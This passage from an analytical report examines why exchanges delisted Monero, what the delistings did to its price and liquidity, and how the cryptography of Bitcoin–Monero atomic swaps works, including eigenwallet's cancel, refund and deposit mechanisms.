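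The United States has no comparable ban. Under the same federal law, Kraken sells Monero to Americans, while Coinbase has never listed it. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said in 2020 that regulators would be "up in arms" if it did.

In October 2026 FinCEN withdrew two proposed rules that would have increased reporting on private crypto transactions. One, from 2023, would have treated international crypto mixing as a class of transactions "of primary money laundering concern". It would have required banks and exchanges to report any such transaction, including the wallet and IP addresses involved, and to keep records of the customer's identity. The other dealt with customers who manage their own wallets. *Treasury Just Chose Crypto Privacy Over Surveillance* (Daodu, 2026) reports that the withdrawal notice cited a presidential working group's emphasis on lawful users' right to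 transact privately.

The withdrawal changes little for an exchange deciding whether to list Monero, because neither rule was aimed at privacy coins or had come into force. Exchanges must still verify their customers, report suspicious activity and screen for sanctioned parties. FinCEN can still act against particular foreign mixers. Its order against MEXC a month later showed that it can also cut a foreign exchange off from the American financial system without any new rule. That power probably worries compliance departments more than the proposals did.

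### Did the EU rule cause the delistings?

News coverage often presents the delistings as a response to EU law. In mid-2024 Blockworks wrote that MiCA's restrictions had led exchanges operating in the EU to largely drop privacy coins. The dealer's page says that 73 exchanges dropped Monero in 2025, but doesn't list them. It also attributes early removals across the EU to a July 2027 deadline, which it wrongly says comes from MiCA.

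The AMLR's ban cannot have caused the earliest removals, because its clause on privacy coins only became public in November 2022, in leaked amendments. By then Japanese and South Korean exchanges, Bittrex and Huobi had removed privacy coins. OKX and Binance acted later, but before the EU adopted the law in May 2024. They could have anticipated the law, and EU negotiators reached a provisional deal in January 2024, a few weeks before Binance's announcement. But Binance did not mention the deal, and the monitoring tag came before it.

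The EU rule also fits poorly with where the delistings happened. It gives an exchange a reason to close a market to EU customers, as Kraken did, but does not require OKX, Binance or KuCoin to close theirs to customers in Brazil or Thailand. Supporters of the EU explanation can reply that a single worldwide policy is simpler to run, and that a coin is less worth listing without European customers. This is plausible, particularly for an exchange that wants to keep a European licence, but it makes the EU rule one reason among several for delisting.

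The AMLR may not explain KuCoin's delisting, even though the timing, only seven months before the ban applies, makes it the most tempting case to attribute to the regulation. KuCoin's November notice covered only Monero. If the exchange had been removing everything the EU classes as anonymity-enhancing, it would have had reason to remove coins such as Zcash too, unless it read the ban narrowly.

Blockworks also raised the possibility that exchanges dropped privacy coins partly because customers had lost interest. The coins' share of the crypto market's value fell from a peak of about 5% in 2017 to less than 0.5% by mid-2024. Falling interest could help explain some of the earlier removals, but it does not explain KuCoin's decision well, because KuCoin was the busiest venue in the market it gave up.

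Pressure to meet the FATF's standards, which is older and more general than the AMLR, explains most of the delistings. Exchanges have faced this pressure since 2019, and the standards are hard to meet with Monero. The penalties for failing to comply have grown, while the income from one coin is limited. National rules and enforcement influence when a particular exchange delists.

The EU ban will probably matter more for whether exchanges can relist privacy coins. An exchange that dropped Monero under its own listing policy can reverse the decision, as Binance did with its delisting plan in 2023. From July 2027, firms covered by the AMLR will not have that choice.

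### Why Zcash fared differently

In the early removals, Coincheck, Upbit, Bittrex, Huobi and OKX all dropped both Monero and Zcash. The coins' treatment diverged in 2024, when Binance removed Monero but kept Zcash, which had also been at risk of removal.

Zcash fared differently from Monero because its developers could adapt it to an exchange's needs. Binance wanted deposits to come only from transparent addresses, so that it could see the coins' source and return any it did not accept. Zcash's developers then designed a type of address that compliant wallets will pay only from transparent funds. Monero could not offer an equivalent because it has no transparent version.

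American exchanges had already drawn the same distinction. In 2023 both Coinbase and Kraken supported Zcash, while only Kraken offered Monero.

In August 2026 Zcash also gained a US exchange-traded fund, whose shares investors can buy through an ordinary brokerage account. Such a fund needs a custodian that can hold the coins and show auditors that they are there, which is straightforward with transparent Zcash. It also needs a reliable market price, which is easier to establish for a coin that still trades on large regulated exchanges.

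The fund makes it easier to invest in Zcash, but not to use it privately. Its shareholders hold their shares through a broker that knows who they are, and they cannot use those shares to make a shielded payment.

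## Before-and-after studies: what delisting did to price and liquidity

Monero's price fell from above $160 to about $100 in roughly twelve hours after Binance announced on 6 February 2024 that it would drop the coin. CryptoSlate's *Monero rebounds with 23% gain, marking recovery from news of Binance delisting* put the loss at about 37%. The price recovered part of the loss the next day, but a 23% gain from $100 would bring it to only about $123. Before this fall, Monero had not traded below $120 since November 2022, according to Forkast.

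A fall that steep, within hours of the news, is good evidence that the news caused it. It is weaker evidence of how long the effect lasted, and it does not show whether people used Monero less. To study these questions, researchers have compared Monero with other coins and counted trades before and after a service changed its rules.

### Monero's price from 2024 to 2026

| When | Price | Event |
|---|---|---|
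| Early February 2024 | Above $160 | The days before Binance's announcement |
| 6 February 2024 | About $100 | Binance announces the delisting |
| Late April 2025 | $317 | A suspected thief swaps $330 million in bitcoin for Monero |
| January 2026 | $797.73, a record | A thief converts coins from a $282 million theft |
| 3 November 2026 | About $625 | Three days before the US order against MEXC |
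| 26 November 2026 | $525.36, then $446.54 | KuCoin announces its delisting |

KuCoin's delisting notice cut Monero's price on Kraken by 15% in less than five hours, according to Belov. Kraken was keeping its Monero market open, so the fall spread beyond the exchange that was delisting the coin. In percentage terms, it was less than half the fall that followed Binance's announcement, although Iqbal (2026), in *KuCoin delists Monero*, called KuCoin the coin's last deep market.

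Monero fell by about $100 between 3 November and KuCoin's notice, more than the $79 it lost afterwards. Traders may have expected KuCoin's decision, because in those weeks the US Treasury acted against MEXC and MEXC stopped trading Monero. A general fall in cryptocurrency prices could also explain the earlier drop, and Monero's price alone is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

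### How a synthetic control works

To measure what a delisting did, a researcher needs to know what Monero would have cost if the exchange had kept it. Nobody can observe that, so the synthetic control method builds a stand-in from other coins:

1. The researchers choose a pool of comparison coins, called donors, that did not go through a delisting.
2. They give each donor a weight. No weight is negative, and together they add up to one. A computer searches for the weights that make the mix resemble Monero as closely as possible before the delisting.
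3. They keep the weights fixed and follow the mix after the delisting. Its path is their estimate of where Monero would have gone.
4. They subtract the mix from the real price. If *M* is Monero's price on a given day and *D₁*, *D₂* and so on are the donors' prices, the estimated effect is *M* − (*w₁D₁* + *w₂D₂* + …), where each *w* is a weight.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best mix is 50% coin A, 30% coin B and 20% coin C, and that every price starts at 100. A week after the announcement, Monero is at 75, A at 98, B at 105 and C at 95. The mix is then at 99.5, so the estimated effect is −24.5. If the whole market had fallen and the mix were at 80, the same drop in Monero would give an estimate of only −5.

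Researchers usually check such a result with placebo tests, repeating the calculation for each donor as if an exchange had delisted it on the same day. If there are 19 donors and Monero's gap is larger than all of theirs, the probability of that ranking by chance alone is about one in twenty.

### The study of Binance's delisting

Renwick and Gleasure (2026), in *Are The Regulators Winning The Fight With Anonymity-Enhancing Coins?*, applied the method to Binance's removal of Monero. They found a significant negative effect on the price after allowing for market conditions, and no immediate recovery. This supports the view that the delisting lowered the price, but their abstract does not give the size of the effect, the comparison coins, the period or any robustness checks. The 37% fall is a raw change, so it can't substitute for their estimate.

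The result depends heavily on the choice of donor coins, because the method assumes that the event did not affect them. *Estimating the Impact of the Bitcoin Halving on Its Price* (2025), which uses the same method to study a scheduled cut in the supply of new bitcoins, acknowledges that this assumption is questionable for Bitcoin, whose price tends to drive the rest of the market. Monero is too small to move the market in this way, so large, unrelated coins are fairly safe donors for it.

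Other privacy coins resemble Monero most, but they are riskier donors. In January 2024 Binance put its monitoring tag on both Monero and Zcash. Zcash lost almost 19% in about a week and Monero almost 3%, according to DL News' *Monero and Zcash's liquidity dries up as Binance eyes delisting privacy coins*. If Monero's removal in February made Zcash holders fear that Zcash would be delisted too, Zcash would also have fallen, and a mix containing it would understate Monero's loss. If investors instead moved money from Monero into Zcash, the mix would overstate the loss.

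Another difficulty is that Monero's low liquidity may have contributed to the delisting. Kaiko's *ETF Anticipation Triggers Volatility* (2024), a newsletter from a crypto data company, warned in January that Binance might drop both Monero and Zcash for that reason. If so, some of the later weakness could have occurred without the delisting. That might explain a slow decline, but it is unlikely to explain why Monero lost a third of its price in half a day.

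Renwick and Gleasure conclude that regulatory intervention can influence the market performance of privacy coins by leading to delistings. Their price comparison covers only the effect of delisting on price. Linking the delistings to regulation requires other evidence, since Binance told customers only about a review of its listings.

DL News reported some of that evidence. Binance had pleaded guilty in November 2023 to violating US banking law, and its settlement required stronger controls against money laundering. Reuben Yap, who runs the privacy coin Firo, said Binance first asked his project to remove all its privacy features. Regulatory pressure therefore probably motivated Monero's delisting too, but that pressure came largely from the United States.

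The study is also an imperfect guide to the EU's 2027 ban. Its subtitle refers to Binance's "European Delisting Of Monero", but Binance removed the coin worldwide. Losing the world's largest exchange everywhere should hurt Monero more than losing the remaining regulated accounts in one region. Traders have known the EU's date since 2024, so the price may react very little when the ban takes effect.

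### Later rallies, and the difference between price and use

Monero's price rose about sixfold between its low in February 2024 and 3 November 2026. That does not refute Renwick and Gleasure's finding, because they compare Monero's price with what it would have been without the delisting, rather than with its earlier price. If Monero would have reached $700 by November 2026 had Binance still listed it, then a price of $625 would mean that the delisting lowered the price by $75.

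The rally does rule out some stronger claims, such as that losing Binance would destroy Monero's value. The study's finding of "no immediate recovery" leaves open whether the effect had faded by 2026. A synthetic control becomes less reliable with time, because other exchanges' decisions, new laws and large thefts also affect the real coin but not the mix. By late 2026, it would be very hard to isolate the effect of Binance's delisting almost three years earlier.

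A lower price also doesn't show that people used Monero less. Someone who wants to send $50 needs about 0.31 XMR at a price of $160 and 0.42 XMR at $120, and can make the payment either way. Investors may sell because they expect fewer future buyers, while people who already pay with the coin keep using it. Renwick and Gleasure introduce their study with a disagreement over whether delistings reduce a coin's value or the coin continues to prosper in shadow markets, but both could happen at once.

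Monero's price and network activity have moved separately. Bitfinex's *The Fortunes of Monero* noted that daily transactions reached a record in March 2024, weeks after Binance delisted the coin, though it warned that spam might explain the surge. FXStreet's *Monero price surge likely attributable to large hack* (2025) reported that when the price jumped in April 2025, active wallets and network activity did not rise to match.

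### ShapeShift before and after identity checks

An older study of ShapeShift, a service that swapped one cryptocurrency for another, counts trades instead of measuring prices. Users sent their old coins to an address that ShapeShift provided and received the new ones at an address they had given. ShapeShift did not store users' coins, and until October 2018 it did not require an account. It then introduced identity checks but kept offering Monero, so the change makes it possible to test the effect of identity checks without a delisting.

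Yousaf, Kappos and Meiklejohn (2019), in *Tracing Transactions Across Cryptocurrency Ledgers*, had been downloading ShapeShift's public list of recent trades every five seconds since November 2017. They collected 2.8 million trades over almost thirteen months. Their daily averages for the month on either side of the change were as follows:

| Trades per day | Month before | Month after | Change |
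|---|---|---|---|
| Monero sent in by users | 136 | 47 | −65% |
| Monero paid out to users | 316 | 62 | −80% |
| Dash sent in by users | 128 | 81 | −37% |
| Dash paid out to users | 103 | 42 | −59% |
| Zcash sent in by users | 164 | 116 | −29% |
| Zcash paid out to users | 69 | 43 | −38% |

Monero and Dash had the largest declines of the currencies Yousaf and colleagues compared. Before the checks, users bought Monero through ShapeShift more than twice as often as they sold it; afterwards, they bought it only about a third more often. Many customers had probably come to ShapeShift to get Monero without giving their names.

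Zcash's smaller decline fits that reading, because most people who bought Zcash there did not use its privacy features. Of the 29,003 Zcash payouts the researchers traced over the whole period, about 7% were shielded, either directly or in the next transaction.

ShapeShift's total trade also fell after the change. Bitcoin's price was largely steady at the time, so a market slump does not obviously explain the drop. The evidence also covers only a month on each side of the change and counts every trade equally, regardless of its value. ShapeShift's list of trades was incomplete, since some of the researchers' own test trades never appeared on it.

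More importantly, ShapeShift's data doesn't distinguish customers who gave up Monero from those who moved to a rival, such as a private seller or another swap service without identity checks. The study is good historical evidence that identity checks drive Monero users away from the service that introduces them, but not that total trading in Monero fell by 65% or 80%. The choice of other services in 2018 was also different from today's.

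### Order-book depth and quote spreads

Customers who move elsewhere may pay more to trade. On an exchange, the cost depends on the order book, which lists the offers to buy (bids) and offers to sell (asks) that nobody has accepted yet. The bid-ask spread is the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask, and the mid-price is halfway between the two.

Market depth measures how much someone can trade before the price moves. Depth at 1% is the total value of bids and asks within 1% of the mid-price. At a mid-price of $450, it covers orders between $445.50 and $454.50. If the bids in that range total $900,000, a person who sells that much at once will use them up and push the price down by 1%. The seller will receive less on average than the price on the screen, a loss traders call slippage.

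Most of the depth usually comes from market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell and earn the spread between their two prices. Clara Medalie, Kaiko's research director, told DL News in January 2024 that the delistings suggested market makers did not want to provide liquidity for privacy coins. If market makers leave, an ordinary order moves the price further.

Kaiko's *The Fraught Future of Privacy Tokens* (2023) found that market depth within 0.1% of the mid-price had improved significantly over the previous year, even though prices and volumes had fallen. Seven months later, after OKX's delistings, Kaiko's January 2024 newsletter put the combined 1% depth of Monero, Zcash, Dash and ROSE at a record low of $5 million. Kaiko said the delistings had worsened a decline that began with the wider fall in crypto markets.

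Monero's 1% depth dropped to $1.8 million after Binance's announcement, according to CoinDesk's *Monero fell to all time low after Binance delists privacy token*. The "all time low" in the headline refers to depth, since Monero's price had been far lower in earlier years.

Some trading moved to exchanges with less oversight. Coinspeaker's *Monero (XMR), ZCash (ZEC) and Other Privacy Coins Face Highest Delisting* (2024) cited Kaiko's count of 60 privacy-coin delistings by early October that year, the most since 2021. Two lightly supervised exchanges, Poloniex and Yobit, handled nearly 40% of trading in the leading privacy coins, up from 18% in 2021. Coinspeaker also reported that demand there was often greater than the order books could meet.

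A thin market can exaggerate gains as well as losses, which makes it harder to judge a delisting's harm from the price. According to DL News, a suspected thief swapped $330 million in bitcoin for Monero through six exchanges in April 2025, and Monero's price rose 38%. That sum is more than 180 times the market depth that remained after Binance's announcement, though depth may have changed by then.

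According to TodayOnChain, the pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT believed a thief's purchases were partly responsible for the rally of nearly 80% that took Monero to its record price in January 2026. Delistings may therefore have lowered Monero's price in 2024 and later helped to raise it by leaving fewer sellers to absorb a very large purchase.

### Liquidity in 2026

By January 2026, KuCoin handled more than 43% of Monero trading, according to an article republished on MEXC's website. It was still the busiest Monero market on the day it announced its exit, so the closure of that market on 30 November removed a much larger share of trading than a count of delistings would suggest. Some of that trading may reappear on other exchanges, but a coin's market depth can fall even when its volume doesn't.

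Crowdfund Insider's *Monero (XMR) Trading Now More Fragmented after Crypto Exchange Delistings* reports the most detailed figures from 2026. They come from Monivo, a company that compares quotes from swap services, which exchange one coin for another. Monivo collected more than 1,000 quotes from eight services over the 30 days to 31 August. It matched them by coin pair, amount, type of rate and time, then measured how much more the best service would pay out than the worst.

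The median gap between the best and worst quotes from swap services was 3.65% for selling Monero for bitcoin and about 3.07% for buying it with the stablecoin USDT. On a $500 sale for bitcoin, the worst quote would return about $18 less than the best. Crowdfund Insider links these gaps to the delistings, but the gap was already about 2.41% for swapping bitcoin into USDT, two of the most heavily traded cryptocurrencies. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the swap services themselves, with Monero adding roughly one percentage point.

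These figures are only indicative. A gap between rival services is not a bid-ask spread, and customers can avoid most of it by comparing quotes. Monivo has a commercial interest in showing that comparing quotes saves money, and it measured only the services connected to its own system. It also gives no figures from before the delistings, and the snapshot predates the exits of MEXC and KuCoin.

Ransom payments are another sign of how much liquidity matters. Ransomware gangs often ask for Monero and sometimes give a discount to victims who pay in it, yet most ransoms are still paid in bitcoin. Crypto News Navigator's *Monero activity stays above pre-2022 levels despite delistings and tighter liquidity* reported in February 2026 that the analysis firm TRM Labs attributes this to bitcoin being easier to buy and convert in large amounts. Monero's price had also been about two and a half times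 as volatile as bitcoin's over the previous 30 days. Low liquidity and volatility are serious problems for a gang that has to convert millions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Someone exchanging a few hundred dollars would lose far less to a thin market.

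## Protocol analysis: how an atomic swap between Bitcoin and Monero works

As exchanges drop Monero, people can still trade it directly with each other, but one of them has to send first. If Bob sends Alice 0.1 bitcoin and she keeps her Monero, he has no exchange to complain to, and nobody can reverse a Bitcoin payment. Escrow markets deal with this by appointing an arbitrator, while an atomic swap uses cryptography to ensure that Alice cannot take the bitcoin without publishing a number that Bob needs to take the Monero.

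### Why the usual contract fails

A Bitcoin forum user called TierNolan proposed atomic swaps in 2013. The classic version relies on a hashed timelock contract, a rule attached to coins on the ledger. Hoenisch and Soriano del Pino (2021), in *Atomic Swaps between Bitcoin and Monero*, describe how it works for bitcoin and ether. Suppose Carol has bitcoin and Dan has ether:

1. Carol picks a random secret *x* and computes its hash *h*. She locks her bitcoin under the rule that Dan can take it by presenting a number that hashes to *h*. If he does not, she gets it back after a deadline.
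2. Dan locks his ether for Carol under the same *h*, with an earlier deadline.
3. Carol presents *x* to take the ether, which puts *x* on a public ledger.
4. Dan reads *x* there and takes the bitcoin.

Monero cannot support Dan's half of this arrangement because it has no scripts, the small programs that attach conditions to coins. The owner spends a Monero coin by signing with its key, and there is no way to let someone else claim it by presenting a number or to return it to the sender after two days. The classic swap also has a privacy flaw, because the same *h* appears on both ledgers and anyone can use it to match the two halves and follow the proceeds.

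In 2020, Gugger, a developer also known as h4sh3d, published a way around the problem that puts all the conditions on Bitcoin's ledger and needs only ordinary payments on Monero's. That September, Gugger asked the Monero community for 2,727 XMR to build it (h4sh3d, 2020, *Monero Atomic Swaps implementation funding*). Hoenisch and Soriano del Pino, of the software group COMIT, published a modified version in 2021. COMIT's program later developed into UnstoppableSwap, now called eigenwallet.

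### A Monero key in two halves

Alice is a dealer with Monero, and Bob is a customer with bitcoin. Each picks a secret number, *s*ₐ for Alice and *s*ᵦ for Bob. These are their key shares. They tell each other only the matching public points, *S*ₐ = *s*ₐ*G* and *S*ᵦ = *s*ᵦ*G*, and add them to make the spend key of a joint Monero address:

*S*ₐ + *S*ᵦ = (*s*ₐ + *s*ᵦ)*G*

The private key is therefore *s*ₐ + *s*ᵦ, which neither of them knows. If Alice sends Monero to this address, nobody can spend it until one of them learns the other's share. They also exchange private view keys so that both can see the payment arrive.

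The rest of the protocol controls who learns which share. Bob should learn *s*ₐ when Alice takes his bitcoin, and Alice should learn *s*ᵦ if Bob takes his bitcoin back.

Bitcoin and Monero use different elliptic curves, so each secret needs a public point on both. Alice could cheat by using one number for her Bitcoin point and another for her Monero point. When she took the bitcoin, Bob would learn a number that did not open the Monero address. To prevent this, each party proves that the same secret underlies both points without revealing it. In 2018, Noether described a method that commits to the secret's binary digits on both curves and shows that they match.

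The proof also stops Bob from choosing his share dishonestly. Suppose he already knows the private key to some point *X*. He could wait for Alice's *S*ₐ and then announce *X* − *S*ₐ as his own point. The joint key would then be *X*, and he could take Alice's Monero as soon as it arrived. He cannot do this if he has to prove he knows the secret behind his point.

### The signature that reveals a secret

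An adaptor signature is an incomplete signature that the recipient can check but can complete only with a particular secret. It is easiest to explain with Schnorr signatures, one of the two kinds that Bitcoin accepts. Bob's private key is *b*, his public key is *B* = *bG*, and *m* is the transaction that pays the bitcoin to Alice. All the points here are on Bitcoin's curve.

1. Bob picks a random number *n* and computes *N* = *nG* and the hash *e* = *H*(*N* + *S*ₐ, *B*, *m*).
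2. He sends Alice *N* and the incomplete signature *σ′* = *n* + *eb*.
3. Alice checks that *σ′G* = *N* + *eB*, so she knows that adding her secret will produce a valid signature. She cannot use *σ′* as it stands, because Bob computed *e* from *N* + *S*ₐ rather than from *N*.
4. She completes it as *σ* = *σ′* + *s*ₐ. Now *σG* = (*N* + *S*ₐ) + *eB*, the equation that Bitcoin's network checks.
5. When she publishes *σ*, Bob subtracts the number he sent her: *σ* − *σ′* = *s*ₐ.

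If Bob sent 5,120 and 5,871 appears on the ledger, he subtracts the first from the second to get Alice's share, 751. Real values have up to 78 digits and wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. Other people see only the completed signature, so they cannot do the subtraction.

The deployed software uses ECDSA, Bitcoin's original signature scheme. According to eigenwallet's *What is eigenswap?*, the software implements Hoenisch and Soriano del Pino's protocol, which applies adaptor signatures to ECDSA. In this protocol, Alice completes the signature by dividing by her secret instead of adding it, so Bob recovers the secret as a ratio instead of a difference.

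### The successful path

Suppose Bob wants to sell 0.1 BTC when a bitcoin costs about $61,500 and an XMR about $469, close to the prices in late November 2026. His bitcoin is worth $6,150, which would buy about 13.1 XMR at the market price. According to eigenwallet, dealers usually charge 0.5% to 4% above the market price. If Alice charges 2% above it, Bob gets 12.86 XMR, worth about $120 less than his bitcoin.

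Before any coins move, their programs exchange keys and proofs and prepare the transactions they would need if the swap failed. Bob does not lock his bitcoin until he has what he needs to get it back. The swap then runs as follows:

1. **Bob locks the bitcoin.** He sends 0.1 BTC to an output that requires signatures from both him and Alice.
2. **Alice locks the Monero.** She waits for enough new Bitcoin blocks to make Bob's payment hard to reverse, then sends 12.86 XMR to the joint address.
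3. **Bob sends the adaptor signature.** His program sees the Monero arrive, waits for confirmations and gives Alice an incomplete signature on the transaction that pays her.
4. **Alice redeems the bitcoin.** She completes Bob's signature with *s*ₐ, adds her own and publishes the transaction.
5. **Bob claims the Monero.** He works out *s*ₐ from the published signature, adds *s*ᵦ and moves the 12.86 XMR to an address of his own.

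Bob has no deadline for the last step, because Alice still does not know *s*ᵦ. But he needs to keep his swap data, because if he loses his only copy, nobody can recover the Monero.

### Cancel, refund and punish

Either party may stop cooperating partway through the swap, so the protocol sets deadlines measured in Bitcoin blocks, which arrive about every ten minutes. eigenwallet's *Atomic Swap protocol explained* gives the current settings.

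**Cancel.** If the swap has not finished after 24 Bitcoin confirmations, or about four hours, either party can publish a cancel transaction. It moves the bitcoin to another output that needs both parties' signatures, so Alice can no longer redeem it in the normal way. The wait used to be 72 blocks, or about 12 hours, according to eigenwallet's earlier guide, *Cancel, Refund, and Punish explained*.

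**Refund.** Bob can now take back his bitcoin, but he needs Alice's signature. During the preparation she gave him only an adaptor signature that he has to complete with *s*ᵦ. When he publishes the refund, she learns *s*ᵦ and can take back her Monero.

**Punish.** If Bob never claims his refund, Alice cannot recover her Monero. After another 144 blocks, or about 24 hours, she can take the 0.1 BTC instead. The punish transaction reveals neither share, so the Monero stays locked. Alice can still send Bob her share, which would let him claim the 12.86 XMR. Eigenwallet says most dealers do so because they lose nothing by it, but warns customers not to rely on this.

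The table shows what each party can lose by going offline, leaving aside transaction fees.

| Who goes offline | Bob's outcome | Alice's outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, before she locks her Monero | Gets back 0.1 BTC after about 4 hours | Keeps her Monero |
| Alice, after she locks her Monero but before she redeems | Gets back 0.1 BTC after about 4 hours | Recovers 12.86 XMR after Bob's refund |
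| Bob, after both lock, but he returns in the refund window | Gets back 0.1 BTC | Recovers 12.86 XMR |
| Bob, after both lock, for more than about 28 hours | Can lose 0.1 BTC, and gets the Monero only if Alice helps | Can take 0.1 BTC |
| Bob, after Alice redeems | Claims 12.86 XMR when he returns | Keeps 0.1 BTC |

Going offline is more dangerous for Bob than for Alice. The punish transaction does not depend on Alice having locked any Monero. If Bob locks his bitcoin and disappears, a dishonest Alice could send no Monero, cancel the swap, wait a day and take the bitcoin. To prevent this, Bob needs to run his app for only a few minutes during the refund window.

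Alice's main risk is redeeming too late. Suppose she publishes her transaction just before the four-hour deadline and it is still unconfirmed when the deadline passes. Bob can read *s*ₐ from the unconfirmed transaction and try to get a cancel transaction into a block first. If he succeeds, he can take the Monero and then refund his bitcoin. Hoenisch and Soriano del Pino therefore require Alice to redeem only when she has enough time left for her transaction to confirm.

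### The value of waiting

The price is fixed at the start of a swap, but Bob can watch the market before he sends the adaptor signature. This gives him a call option, the right but not the obligation to buy at a set price. Suppose Alice has locked 12.86 XMR and Monero then rises by 8% while bitcoin stays flat. Bob completes the swap and gets Monero worth about $6,510 for his $6,150. If Monero instead falls by 8%, he cancels, takes his refund and avoids paying $6,150 for Monero worth about $5,550.

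*hardfork(v4): Spam deterrence* (binarybaron, November 2025) pointed out that this option cost a customer only the fees for three Bitcoin transactions. A dealer with large reserves could use the same weakness to sabotage a smaller competitor by posing as a customer, starting swaps that tied up the competitor's Monero and then asking for refunds. eigenwallet's *Anti-spam deposit* says this could block the competitor's funds for up to 36 hours.

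Dealers can now require a deposit. With a 5% deposit, Bob would at first get back only 0.095 BTC from a cancelled swap. The other 0.005 BTC, worth about $308, would usually follow after a short delay, but Alice could withhold it. In February 2026 the developers capped the deposit at 20%, and a deposit of that size would put about $1,230 of Bob's money at risk.

Users disagreed about the deposit. One of its developers conceded that it shifted some of the required trust from dealers to customers, but said dealers had no incentive to withhold deposits because they would gain nothing by it. A critic replied that dealers would gain nothing by releasing deposits either, and wanted to cap the penalty at a dealer's normal fee, then about 2%. Another user answered that Monero could easily move 5% to 8% in 12 hours. If so, a 2% penalty would often be too small to stop customers from cancelling when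 the price fell.

The shorter cancel deadline also supports a smaller deposit than the original 12-hour wait would have needed. If prices move randomly, the size of a typical move grows with the square root of time, so moves of 5% to 8% over 12 hours correspond to about 3% to 5% over four hours. But any deposit weakens the promise of a full refund, because Bob could lose part of his money even if Alice caused the swap to fail.

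Alice also has the option to refuse to lock her Monero if its price rises after Bob locks his bitcoin, or to delay redeeming while she watches the market. Bob then gets a refund but loses the fees and several hours. Alice has a reason not to do this often, because a dealer depends on reputation for repeat business more than a customer does.

### What the protocol does not provide

If both programs work and both parties meet the deadlines, neither can end up with both coins. But Bob still has to find a dealer who owns enough Monero, keeps a server running and is willing to trade with him. He also needs to own bitcoin already, because the swap only exchanges one cryptocurrency for another and does not convert wages or a bank balance into either.

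The protocol also does not ensure a fair price. Within eigenwallet's usual range, Bob would pay a margin of about $31 to $237 on his $6,150. He can compare dealers before he starts, but he cannot renegotiate after locking his bitcoin.

A swap is also slower than a trade on an exchange. In binarybaron's discussion, a user estimated that legitimate swaps usually took 20 to 60 minutes. Much of that time is spent waiting for confirmations. After attackers reorganised Monero's recent blocks in 2025, the developers made the customer's software wait for 22 blocks instead of 12 before treating a Monero payment as safe, according to NewReleases' *github eigenwallet/core 3.0.1*. At Monero's usual pace of one block every two minutes, the wait rose from 24 to 44 minutes.

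The Bitcoin side of a swap is public. Anyone can see Bob lock 0.1 BTC and Alice redeem it, and an exchange that sold Bob the coins can follow them into the swap. A failed swap could be easier to recognise, because the cancel and refund transactions follow a distinctive pattern with known delays.

An outsider would find it much harder to identify the Monero side. The two ledgers do not share a hash as in the classic swap, and Monero hides amounts, so nobody can search for a payment of 12.86 XMR. But Alice knows both halves of the trade. Dealers use the anonymity network Tor to hide their servers' location, but a dealer can still keep records and give them to the police, or may be an investigator. Once Bob moves the coins again, Alice's ability to follow them depends on how well Monero's ring signatures work.

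### Why the app only buys Monero

The eigenwallet app always puts its user in Bob's position, selling bitcoin for Monero. Someone who has Monero and wants bitcoin has to run the separate dealer software and wait for customers. This is a significant limitation for anyone paid in Monero who needs to spend another currency.

The person with bitcoin has to lock it first, which is safe for a dealer who sells Monero but not for one who sells bitcoin. A malicious customer could ask for a swap, wait for the dealer to lock bitcoin and leave without paying anything. The dealer would get the bitcoin back but would pay transaction fees each time. Hoenisch and Soriano del Pino call this a draining attack.

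They sketched another protocol in which Alice, who has the Monero, goes first. She would need a refund transaction with Bob's adaptor signature on it before she locked her coins. If she took the bitcoin and then tried to take back her Monero as well, publishing the refund would reveal a second secret. Bob could use it to reclaim his bitcoin, but only if he was online to notice in time.

Monero does not yet support this design. According to COMIT's documentation, copied in Hack Liberty's *Bitcoin–Monero Cross-chain Atomic Swap*, work on the design could not continue without changes to Monero. One obstacle is that Alice and Bob would have to sign a transaction spending Monero that was not yet on the ledger.

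The planned FCMP++ upgrade may remove that obstacle. The Monero project says the upgrade includes "transaction chaining", which would let users safely spend coins from unconfirmed transactions. Developers would still have to build and test a new swap protocol.

### Dealers' reliance on exchange prices

The dealer software sets its price by averaging the rates on Kraken, Bitfinex and KuCoin and adding the dealer's margin. It used Kraken alone until December 2025, when the developers added the other two exchanges, as NewReleases' *github eigenwallet/core 3.5.0* records.

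If one rate differs by 10% from the average of the other two, the software stops offering quotes and doesn't start new swaps. At the prices in the example, one XMR costs about 0.0076 BTC. If two exchanges showed that rate and the third showed 0.0085, almost 12% more, the dealer would stop trading. This protects dealers from someone who manipulates the price on one exchange to buy their Monero cheaply. But trouble on one exchange can also interrupt trading by dealers who have no account there.

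KuCoin's closure of its Monero markets in November 2026 put one of these feeds in doubt. If the feed stopped, the software would use the average of Kraken and Bitfinex. If it kept supplying the last price from before the closure, a later move of 10% could halt quotes until the dealer switched KuCoin off. Dealers have been able to do that since April 2026, but NewReleases' *github eigenwallet/core 4.4.1* states that at least one price source must stay on. Rates are valid for ten minutes by default.

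The EU ban does not directly affect this arrangement, because reading a public price does not require an account. A dealer in France can use Kraken's rate even though Kraken no longer offers Monero to French customers. More delistings elsewhere would be a bigger problem. If few exchanges listed Monero, their prices would be easier to manipulate, and dealers would probably charge larger margins to cover the risk. If none did, dealers could change the open-source code to set prices another way, but customers would find it harder to tell whether they were getting a good rate.

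### Later designs

Some newer protocols are designed to reduce the time users must stay online. *LightSwap* (2022) removes the timeout for one of the two parties, which would suit someone trading from a phone with a service that runs all day. In theory, the design can swap bitcoin for Monero, but a contributor to the forum thread *Monero-BCH Atomic Swaps* noted that it requires Monero transactions to be signed in advance, which Monero did not yet allow.

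*Atomic Swaps with Relaxed Assumptions* (Rösler, Schambach and Thomas, 2026) proposes a general protocol that needs timed transactions on only one of the two blockchains. Both parties sign refunds in advance, so neither would have to rely on the other to recover coins from a failed swap. That would remove the punish path's worst outcome, in which Bob loses his bitcoin and the Monero stays locked. The paper also proves that swaps are private under formal assumptions. The protocol's pre-signed refunds may be difficult to use on Monero before FCMP++, for the same reason as LightSwap's.

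Work on Monero's own signatures could also help. *LTRAS* (2026) combines adaptor signatures with a form of ring signature and applies the result to a swap between Bitcoin and Monero. In this swap, Alice gives Bob an incomplete signature on a Monero transaction, much as Bob gives Alice one on a Bitcoin transaction in the deployed protocol. She can also combine coins from several Monero accounts in one swap.

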